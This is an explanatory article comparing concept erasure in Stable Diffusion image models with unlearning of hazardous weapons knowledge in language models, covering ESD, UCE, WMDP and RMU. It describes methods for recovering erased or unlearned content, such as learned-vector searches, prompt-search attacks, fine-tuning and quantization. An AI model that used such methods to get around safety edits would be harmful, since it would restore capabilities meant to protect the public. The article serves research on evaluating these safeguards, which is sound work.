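# What image-model concept erasure teaches about language-model unlearning

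## What it means to remove something from an image model or a language model

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, person or kind of content. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some material, and the term is now used mostly for language models. The motives are similar. A company may want an image generator that will not imitate a living painter, or a language model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and training a new model from scratch is usually far too expensive.

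Work on erasing concepts from image generators picked up in 2023 with methods such as Erased Stable Diffusion. Work on removing hazardous knowledge from language models (knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) followed soon after, much of it scored on WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. In both fields, the early methods looked successful on their own tests, but other researchers then recovered the supposedly erased material. How each kind of model uses what it has learned helps explain why this was possible.

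### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which make pictures by taking noise away. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems built on. Take a training image $x_0$, add a little random noise to it, then a little more, and carry on for 1,000 steps until practically nothing but static remains. This part involves no learning, and a shortcut gives the noisy image at any step $t$ directly:

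$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Training consists of drawing an image, a step and some noise at random, mixing them, and adjusting a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ so that it predicts the noise from the mixture. The quantity to minimise is the squared error of that prediction:

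$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

An image model generates a picture by reversing the process of adding noise. The sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts a scaled portion of the noise that the network predicts, adds back a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step zero. The weights (the network's learned numbers) amount to a rule for how to adjust a noisy image. A concept such as "Van Gogh" is a tendency in those adjustments, not a set of stored pictures that someone could delete.

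*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation this requires and added a way to steer it with text. In this design, the basis of Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. The model adds and removes noise in this latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent $z_0$ into pixels. A separate text encoder converts the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors $\tau(y)$, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder is usually a pre-trained model called CLIP (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023).

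The prompt reaches the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

The half-finished image, in the network's internal form $\varphi(z_t)$, supplies the queries $Q$, one for each location. The prompt supplies the keys $K$ and the values $V$, one of each for every token. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token, the softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a blend of the values in those proportions. A patch that is becoming a dog will draw heavily on the token "dog". In Stable Diffusion the network does this at several resolutions, from 64 down to 8, and the prompt affects the image only through this step. An engineer can therefore make the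 words "Van Gogh" stop working by changing only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that compute the keys and values from the prompt. This does not show whether the network could still paint a Van Gogh in response to something other than those words.

One more ingredient matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed blanking out the prompt for a random fraction of training examples, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a description $c$ and without one. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

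$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one number in the latent with the prompt and 0.2 without it. With $w = 2$, the guided value is $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.1$, which is larger than both predictions. Setting $w = 0$ turns guidance off, and raising $w$ improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses the other common form of the formula, the unconditional prediction plus $s$ times the difference between the two predictions, which is equivalent when $s = 1 + w$. The difference acts as a direction, the network's estimate of what the prompt adds. Reversing its sign gives a direction away from the prompt, which is the idea behind Erased Stable Diffusion.

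The denoising network in these early systems was a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) notes that recent generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers (the architecture behind language models) and a different training objective, flow matching, and that many erasure methods for U-Nets do not carry over directly. Newer generators still use guidance, but joint attention, in which image patches and text tokens pass through the same layers, has largely replaced cross-attention.

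### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) has a small example: after "I like", a model might give "AI" a probability of 0.3, "eat" 0.2 and "study" 0.1, with the remainder spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The program picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of these steps, and training minimises its negative logarithm over a very large body of text:

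$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the next word in the real text is "eat", the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. Adjusting the weights until "eat" has a probability of 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.7. The training text has no labels showing which sentences contain facts. The model learns some virology from virology papers because doing so makes the next word easier to predict.

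Inside the model, each position in the text carries a vector $h$, and every layer adds two corrections to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where the attention term (MHA) brings in information from other positions and the feed-forward term (FFN) transforms what is already there. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and applies a softmax to get the probabilities. The vectors along the way are the model's internal activations. Since all the layers write to the same running sum, a late layer can drown out something that an earlier layer had worked out. A model could fail to give an answer that is still perfectly legible halfway up.

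In older image generators, text enters through a separate part of the model, where one can at least imagine blocking a concept. Language models differ fairly sharply, because the question, the recalled facts and the answer all pass through the same layers.

### From deleting a record to forgetting a subject

Unlearning began with the narrower problem of deleting individual people's data from trained models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) traces most of the interest to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Its Article 17, in effect since 2018, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think that right also covers models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Retraining a model after every request is impractical, so researchers looked for shortcuts. One early scheme,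 SISA, divides the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only the part of the model trained on the deleted record (*Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026).

This version of the problem has a clean definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as follows. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part whose influence should go, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. Let $\Theta_R$ be the model that results from training from scratch on $R$ alone, and $\Theta'$ the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. Unlearning succeeds to within a tolerance $\tau$ if

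$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The symbol $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights, and the definition has to compare distributions of possible results. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are identical. The distance can be measured on the weights or only on the model's behaviour, but the comparison is always with a model trained without $F$.

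Researchers later took on broader targets, such as an art style or the ability to plan a cyberattack, that can't be specified as a list of training images or documents. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish unlearning particular samples from unlearning concepts, and report that concept unlearning has no agreed standard. Early studies counted a concept as removed if it didn't appear when a user asked for it by name. Later work set the harder goal of making any output that contains the concept unlikely, whatever the prompt. That goal requires a perfect judge of whether a picture contains, say, cubism, and Feng and colleagues assume that such a judge exists.

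In work on removing concepts and capabilities, the term "forget set" has widened to mean any sample of material that represents what the model should lose, and it need not come from the training data. The retain set is material on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Collateral damage is any loss of ability outside the target.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for claims measured against a retrained model. They class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression because it doesn't specify any training data to delete. The usual objection is that retraining a frontier model to check is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge the deeper problem that a retrained model may still answer the forbidden questions, because the same facts appear elsewhere in $R$. That is acceptable for a privacy request but a failure for hazardous knowledge, so matching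 *some* retrained model cannot be the whole goal in the second case. Feng and colleagues go further and reject retraining as a gold standard for generative models, citing this problem, the cost, and the fact that different runs reach different solutions.

Even so, the retrained model is hard to replace as a point of comparison, because it shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on the data. If a little further training on harmless material brings the forbidden answers back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

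### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues argue that the term "unlearning" has been used for two different aims, removal and suppression. They define removal as eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression means making unwanted content less likely to appear in the outputs, either by further training or by a filter around the model. In their view, most of what is called unlearning in generative AI is suppression.

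They attach two warnings. The first is that a trained model can't be edited like a database. A document can be deleted from a dataset before training, but after training nobody can find the weights that hold a given fact and cut them out. Learned patterns, such as the general idea of Spiderman or of how to make a toxic molecule, are even harder to remove because they may come from thousands of innocent examples, with no single source to delete. They note that high school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules, and that few people would want a model without that knowledge.

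The other warning is that removing something from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. The paper's best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some with Mickey in them. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable mouse. The model fully meets the retraining standard, but Disney might still object to its outputs.

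For concepts and capabilities, the line between removal and suppression has to differ slightly from the one Cooper and colleagues draw, because no list of training examples defines the target. Removal here means that the information is no longer in the weights, however it got there. Suppression means that it is still in the weights but ordinary inputs no longer bring it out. By this definition, CommonCanvas has not removed Mickey, which seems right.

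Suppression can still be useful. Cooper and colleagues think that in many cases the interested parties care mainly about the outputs, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters and watch for misuse. Presenting a suppression method as a removal method is a problem, though, because the two differ greatly in how well they withstand deliberate attempts to recover the content.

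### What a tester can reach

How hard someone can push depends on access, which comes in roughly four levels:

- Text prompts. The tester can paraphrase a question, switch languages, bury it in a longer request or try a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions). Every user of a public service has this much.
- Input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words. A tester who can set these directly may search for a vector that matches no word in any language and still calls up the concept.
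- Internal activations. The tester can train a small classifier to read the answer off the middle layers, which is one kind of probe (a test for knowledge that a model no longer displays), or can alter the activations while the model runs.
- Weights. The tester can train the model further, or compress it by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits.

Information that is absent from the weights should stay absent at all four levels of access, because there is nothing to recover. Suppressed information may come back, because suppression blocks the routes that its designers trained against, and each further level of access opens routes that they may never have tried. Yoon and colleagues collect cases where this happened in language models. Simple rewording frequently brought back supposedly forgotten content, and so, in other studies, did manipulated activations, small amounts of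 further training and plain quantization. The quantization result is especially informative because rounding off a model's weights adds no information about the forget set, so whatever comes back must have been there before.

Other recoveries may not show that the model retained the material. A user can paste the missing facts into the prompt, and the model will reason from them as if it had never lost them. Training on the forget set will teach the material to any model, including one that never saw it. An embedding found by long search might, in principle, encode part of the picture itself. A recovery attack in the strict sense gets material back without teaching it anew. Running the same procedure on a model that never learned the material shows how much of the recovery comes from the procedure itself.

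Who has to worry also depends on access. When a model is behind a company's interface, outsiders can mostly use only prompts. Rombach and colleagues published the weights of their latent diffusion models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights has all four levels at once, with no time limit.

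## Erased Stable Diffusion and the recovery of its erased concepts

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone could switch it off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers trained a model on data without explicit images, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours and only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found that, on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), changes the weights of a finished model in a short run of extra training and needs only the name of the concept.

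### From a probability to a training target

ESD starts from a statement about which images the edited model should produce. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, generates the image $x$, and let $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ be the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. The edited model, with weights $\theta$, should satisfy

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

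The denominator is large for an image that plainly shows the concept, so that image becomes less likely. If the original model was equally likely to produce two images, one with $P(c|x) = 0.9$ and the other with $P(c|x) = 0.01$, the second becomes 90 times as likely as the first with $\eta = 1$ and 8,100 times as likely with $\eta = 2$.

Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for a diffusion model, but sampling doesn't require them. It requires only the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction to nudge an image in to make it more likely. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule, $P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$, then replaces the classifier with quantities the model already has. Since $P(c)$ doesn't depend on the image, its gradient is zero, which leaves

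$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\big(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x|c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

The last step uses Tweedie's formula, a statistical result that links these gradients to noise prediction. At step $t$, the gradient is the predicted noise multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Every term has that same factor, so it cancels. Write $\epsilon^*_c$ for the noise that the original model predicts with the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ for the noise it predicts without a prompt. The training target for the edited model's prediction with the prompt is then

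$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing)$$

The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. Suppose again that the original model predicts 0.5 for one number with the prompt and 0.2 without it. With $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, and with $\eta = 3$ it is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. Guidance then pushes the prediction further in the new direction. At $w = 2$ the original model's guided value was 1.1. If training leaves the blank-prompt prediction at 0.2, the guided value for the model edited with $\eta = 1$ is $3 \times (-0.1) - 2 \times 0.2 = -0.7$.

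Training uses a frozen copy of the original model alongside the copy being edited. The edited copy generates a partly finished image of the concept. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. Training then moves the edited copy's prediction towards this target by minimising the squared error between them. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline, gives the loss in full. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps, one image at a time. They needed no collection of Van Gogh paintings because the method uses what the original model had already learned about his work.

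The first equation in the derivation describes the probability of an image under any circumstances, with no prompt on its left side, but the training target is the model's prediction when the prompt is $c$. This jump turned out to matter. A model trained this way learns to avoid churches when someone asks for one, but the loss does not penalise a church produced from another input. Whether the avoidance spreads to other inputs depends on how the network generalises.

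### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues compared what the different kinds of layers in the network contributed to similar pictures of a car. The cross-attention layers, which read the prompt, contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car whether or not the prompt contained the word.

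Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. Using it to erase Van Gogh removes his style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters. ESD-u trains all the other layers, and using it to erase Van Gogh also removes traces of his style from other artists' pictures. This broader effect is unwanted when the target is one painter, but it is useful for nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that don't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

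The strength $\eta$ involves a similar trade-off. Erasing nudity with $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of the nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, the figures were 92% and 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) applies a negative-guidance target to a newer kind of image generator that produces pictures token by token. It reports much the same pattern, with stronger repulsion erasing more but lowering image quality.

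### The claim of permanence and the tests behind it

Gandikota and colleagues presented the change as permanent. A user can delete a filter that sits outside the model, but an edit to the weights leaves nothing to delete. They wrote that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and that this made the weights safe to distribute. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote only that users cannot *easily* get around it.

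Erasure worked well on ordinary prompts. For artistic styles, 13 people each looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Images from the original model averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16), while images made after ESD-x averaged 1.12. For nudity, ESD-u cut the 796 flagged images to 134, fewer than version 2.0 had produced after extensive retraining.

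Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, prompted the model for each by name, and had an image classifier identify the results. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class, but it also fell to 63.2% on the other nine. The classifier still recognised 54.2% of the images generated after churches were erased, and some of these showed the building without its crosses.

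Gandikota and colleagues also erased the Eiffel Tower using five paraphrases, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model had drawn the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They took this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. The erasure clearly spread beyond the paraphrases, but the edited models still drew almost half as many towers as the original. Someone with the weights can also search for much stranger inputs that bring a concept back, and none of these experiments included such a search.

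### Searching for another way in

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran that search in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They attacked ESD and six other methods, which were, to their knowledge, all the erasure methods published for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023.

Four of the other six also change the weights. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solves directly for new cross-attention matrices, so that an artist's name produces the keys and values of a plain word such as "art". Concept Ablation, from Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the model to treat "Grumpy Cat" as if it were just "cat". *Selective Amnesia* (2023) trains the model to produce a stand-in when given the erased name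 (clowns, in one version of erasing Brad Pitt), while penalising changes to weights that matter for everything else. Forget-Me-Not trains the model to reduce the attention from the image to the concept's name.

The remaining two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the image away from the concept by changing the guidance formula during sampling, and leave the weights unchanged.

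Kumari and colleagues had seen an early sign that erasure could be bypassed when they tested their own method with misspelled prompts. The variant that trained only the text embedding was easy to get around, while training the cross-attention layers was more robust.

Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the erased model, knows which method erased the concept, and can find example pictures through an image search. They didn't let the attacker change the weights, since fine-tuning on enough examples would bring the concept back trivially. The attack adapts Textual Inversion, a technique for giving an image generator a new word for something in a user's own photographs. It searches for a vector $v$ to stand in the place of a word:

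$$v_* = \arg\min_v\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\|^2\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. The search adds noise to the example images and adjusts $v$ to make the erased model predict that noise as accurately as possible. The finished vector then replaces the concept's name in a normal sentence. Six example images were enough for a style, and Pham and colleagues used 30 for an object and 25 for a person. The standard search failed for Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, so they modified it to counteract the altered guidance.

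They used the same ten object classes as Gandikota and colleagues. They also erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, using a celebrity detector to recognise them. The figures below are the percentages of images in which the classifier or detector recognised the erased concept, first when the prompt named it and then with the learned vector.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Objects: by name | Objects: learned vector | People: by name | People: learned vector |
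|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | Yes | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | Yes | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept Ablation | Yes | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | No | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Negative Prompt | No | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |

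Across all seven methods, average recognition of the erased objects rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. The last two rows inflate that average but provide little evidence about removal, because those methods leave the weights unedited, so the concept was still there. For the five methods that change the weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50%, which is a large recovery but well short of the original model's 77.9%.

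Recovery varied widely around these averages. With ESD, the score for churches rose from 0.8% to 87.4%, above the original model's 79.6%, while the score for golf balls reached only 28.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original model. On prompts that named the object, ESD scored 0.2% in Pham and colleagues' tests, but Gandikota and colleagues had measured 12.6%. The two teams worded their prompts slightly differently, which hardly seems enough to explain the gap. If anything, the lower score makes the recovery more striking, because the ESD models that Pham and colleagues attacked looked more thoroughly erased than those in the original ESD paper.

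The study of styles used the earlier design with more people. Fifty participants compared images with real works by artists including Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, and rated the similarity of style from 1 to 5. Images from the erased models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and about 3.7 with the learned vector, higher than the average for the original model's imitations. The results for nudity were similar. A detector's average count of exposed body parts was about 100 for the original model, 26 after erasure and 171 with the learned vector.

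Scores above the original model's are a reason for some caution, because they suggest that the vector contains information from the example pictures beyond what the artist's name used to bring out.

### Where recovery failed

Some attacks had almost no success. In the longer results in the conference version of their paper, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) report that the attack on Selective Amnesia, applied to nudity, raised the average count of body parts only from 2.5 to 5. Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack recovered chain saws in 0.2% of images, and churches and English springer spaniels in none.

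Pham and colleagues found that these models had also become worse at unrelated prompts, with some producing visible artefacts or pictures that didn't match the request. This makes the failures hard to interpret. The concept may really be gone, along with much else, or the model may be too damaged to draw anything a classifier can recognise. The training scripts released for Forget-Me-Not covered only erasing people, so Pham and colleagues had to choose the settings for objects themselves, and they adjusted them until the erasure looked effective. Gentler settings might have left a less damaged model that was easier to attack.

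Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting was the hardest to get around, but it could change the whole meaning of a picture. None of the failed attempts to recover a concept clearly shows that the concept had been removed from a model that otherwise still worked.

### Checking whether the attack teaches the concept

The attacker learns the vector from pictures of the concept, so the concept might come from those pictures rather than from the erased model. Pham and colleagues raised this objection and ran two checks.

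The first check used the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four characters from animated films. A search of LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images and captions, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film version came out after the dataset. Textual Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. For the second check, Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without any zeros. The search for a vector that draws a zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

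The digit experiment is the better design because its two models differ only in whether the training data included zeros. Together, the checks support the claim that the attack relies mostly on what a model has already learned. The claim is also plausible because a single word-sized vector can hold little information about an image and mainly selects among things the network can already generate.

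The evidence is thin, though, because Pham and colleagues showed sample images for both checks but gave no success rates, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 50% or 60% in the table. "Worse" results could also include partial successes. A model that was never trained on a particular painter's work was still trained on the work of thousands of others, and a vector might well combine their styles into a passable imitation. This concern is greatest for styles and faces, and neither check tested it. The ideal control would be a copy of Stable Diffusion trained without any images of churches, then subjected to the same attack and scored by the same classifier, but training one would be very expensive.

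Even so, the recovery of objects seems hard to explain away. The original model had learned these objects from ordinary training data and drew them in 77.9% of images. Half of them came back after the editing with no further change to the weights, and the simplest explanation is that the editing left much of that knowledge in place, though the exact share is unknown.

### Erasure as input filtering

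Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods acted as a kind of input filter. The edited models had learned to respond differently to the concept's name and related prompts, but could still produce the concept from other inputs.

Their best evidence is a transfer test. They took vectors learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased and put them into the original Stable Diffusion, which also produced images in his style. In 2023 they described this as the concept moving to a new place in the word-vector space. The conference version keeps that description in its introduction, but its discussion of the transfer test uses the term suppression instead, which fits the result better. If erasure had moved the concept, vectors pointing to the new location should not have worked in the original model. The better explanation is that many vectors could always produce Van Gogh's style, and erasure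 blocked only some of them.

For UCE, the algebra shows how this can happen. The method chooses a new matrix $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

where the $c_i$ are the encoded names to erase, the $v_i^*$ are the outputs that should replace theirs, and the $c_j$ are names to leave alone. With a single vector $c$ to erase, the solution differs from the old matrix by

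$$W - W^{\text{old}} = (v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^\top M^{-1}, \qquad M = cc^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^\top$$

The edit affects any other input $u$ only through the number $c^\top M^{-1}u$. When that number is zero, the erasure leaves the layer's output unchanged. An attacker therefore needs an input that keeps this number small and still makes the rest of the network generate the concept.

ESD fits the description less neatly. ESD-u changes layers that don't read the prompt, so it doesn't act like an input filter, and some of its effect did reach prompts that never named the target. But its training covers only the prompt $c$. Pham and colleagues argued that erasure methods in general lower the probability of the unwanted images given certain inputs, when the goal is to lower their probability overall. ESD's derivation makes the same jump between the two probabilities. Because the overall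 probability is intractable to compute, Pham and colleagues suggested adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains against those as well.

Chinmay Hegde, the study's senior researcher, went further in a statement from NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, calling it "virtually impossible" to fully excise a concept that a model has reliably learned. The study can't establish that, because it tested only seven methods, all from the first nine months of 2023 and all on Stable Diffusion models.

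Later attacks reached erased concepts in other ways. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024) exploits the way diffusion models let a user add and subtract concepts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) searches for starting noise that produces an image of an erased concept, and reports that this noise is as likely as the noise behind normal images. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) calls the whole field "concept suppression".

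Pham and colleagues acknowledged that their attack had limited practical use, since it needs the model's weights and produces a vector that nobody can type. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes three attacks from late 2023 that addressed these limits by searching for text. Prompting4Debugging uses feedback from the diffusion model to refine a written prompt that an ordinary user could enter. UnlearnDiffAtk also needs access to the diffusion model, and targets models that developers have put through unlearning for safety. Ring-A-Bell searches without that access, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mixes and selects candidate prompts in the space of text embeddings. An attacker can therefore prepare the prompts in advance and try them on a model whose weights are private.

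## RMU and the recovery of unlearned hazardous knowledge

A researcher can check whether an image generator still draws churches by asking for churches and looking at the results. Hazardous knowledge is harder to test for, because a good set of questions about making weapons would itself be dangerous to publish. AI companies and government institutes kept their tests private, so outside researchers had nothing to measure an unlearning method against. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test and an unlearning method, RMU, which later work has used as its main point of comparison.

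### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants set out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of, say, developing a biological agent or breaking into a network. They then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what the attacker would need to know. They deliberately left out the most dangerous material and covered its precursors, its components or closely related material instead.

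At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question, and two more screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. The work cost over $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement page, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The later version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

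Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the biology part of the proxy, although it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first inference is reasonable for an unedited model but much less reliable for one trained specifically to score low.

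Most of the biology questions test factual recall, but nearly 900 of the cybersecurity questions involve reviewing code or analyzing network traffic, which also takes some skill.

### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes a model's internal activations on hazardous text and is designed to preserve them on all other text. Like Erased Stable Diffusion, it uses a frozen copy of the original model alongside the copy being edited.

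The procedure starts by choosing an early layer and drawing a random vector $u$ of length one, which stays the same throughout training. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the edited model's activation at that layer for the token $t$. For each text $x$ in the forget set $F$, with $|x|$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\right]$$

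The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Minimising this loss pulls the activation for every token of hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$, whatever the token means. The retain loss holds activations on the retain set $R$ close to those of the frozen copy, $h_{\theta^*}(t)$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta^*}(t)\|^2\right]$$

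Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. A token in a virology paper with the activation $(1, 0)$ then has a forget loss of $5^2 + 8^2 = 89$, and training moves it far towards the target. A token in a harmless article that has drifted from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.1, 0)$ has a retain loss of only 0.01, but Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the penalty is 12.

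An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the target vector, so a random direction worked just as well. Later layers have trouble processing these oversized activations, and the model answers hazardous questions with gibberish or guesses.

"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced RMU, describes a forget set made of the biology papers behind the WMDP questions and passages about offensive hacking from GitHub, but not the questions themselves. General biology papers were also collected as a retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper suggests that retaining material closer to the target may have brought the unlearned knowledge back.

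RMU needs to update only three neighbouring layers. In Zephyr-7B, these are near the bottom of the model's 32 layers, and the other 29 keep their original weights.

### The original results and a disclosed weakness

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The scores below are percentages, and random guessing would give 25% on all three tests.

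| Model | Biology: before | Biology: after | Cybersecurity: before | Cybersecurity: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

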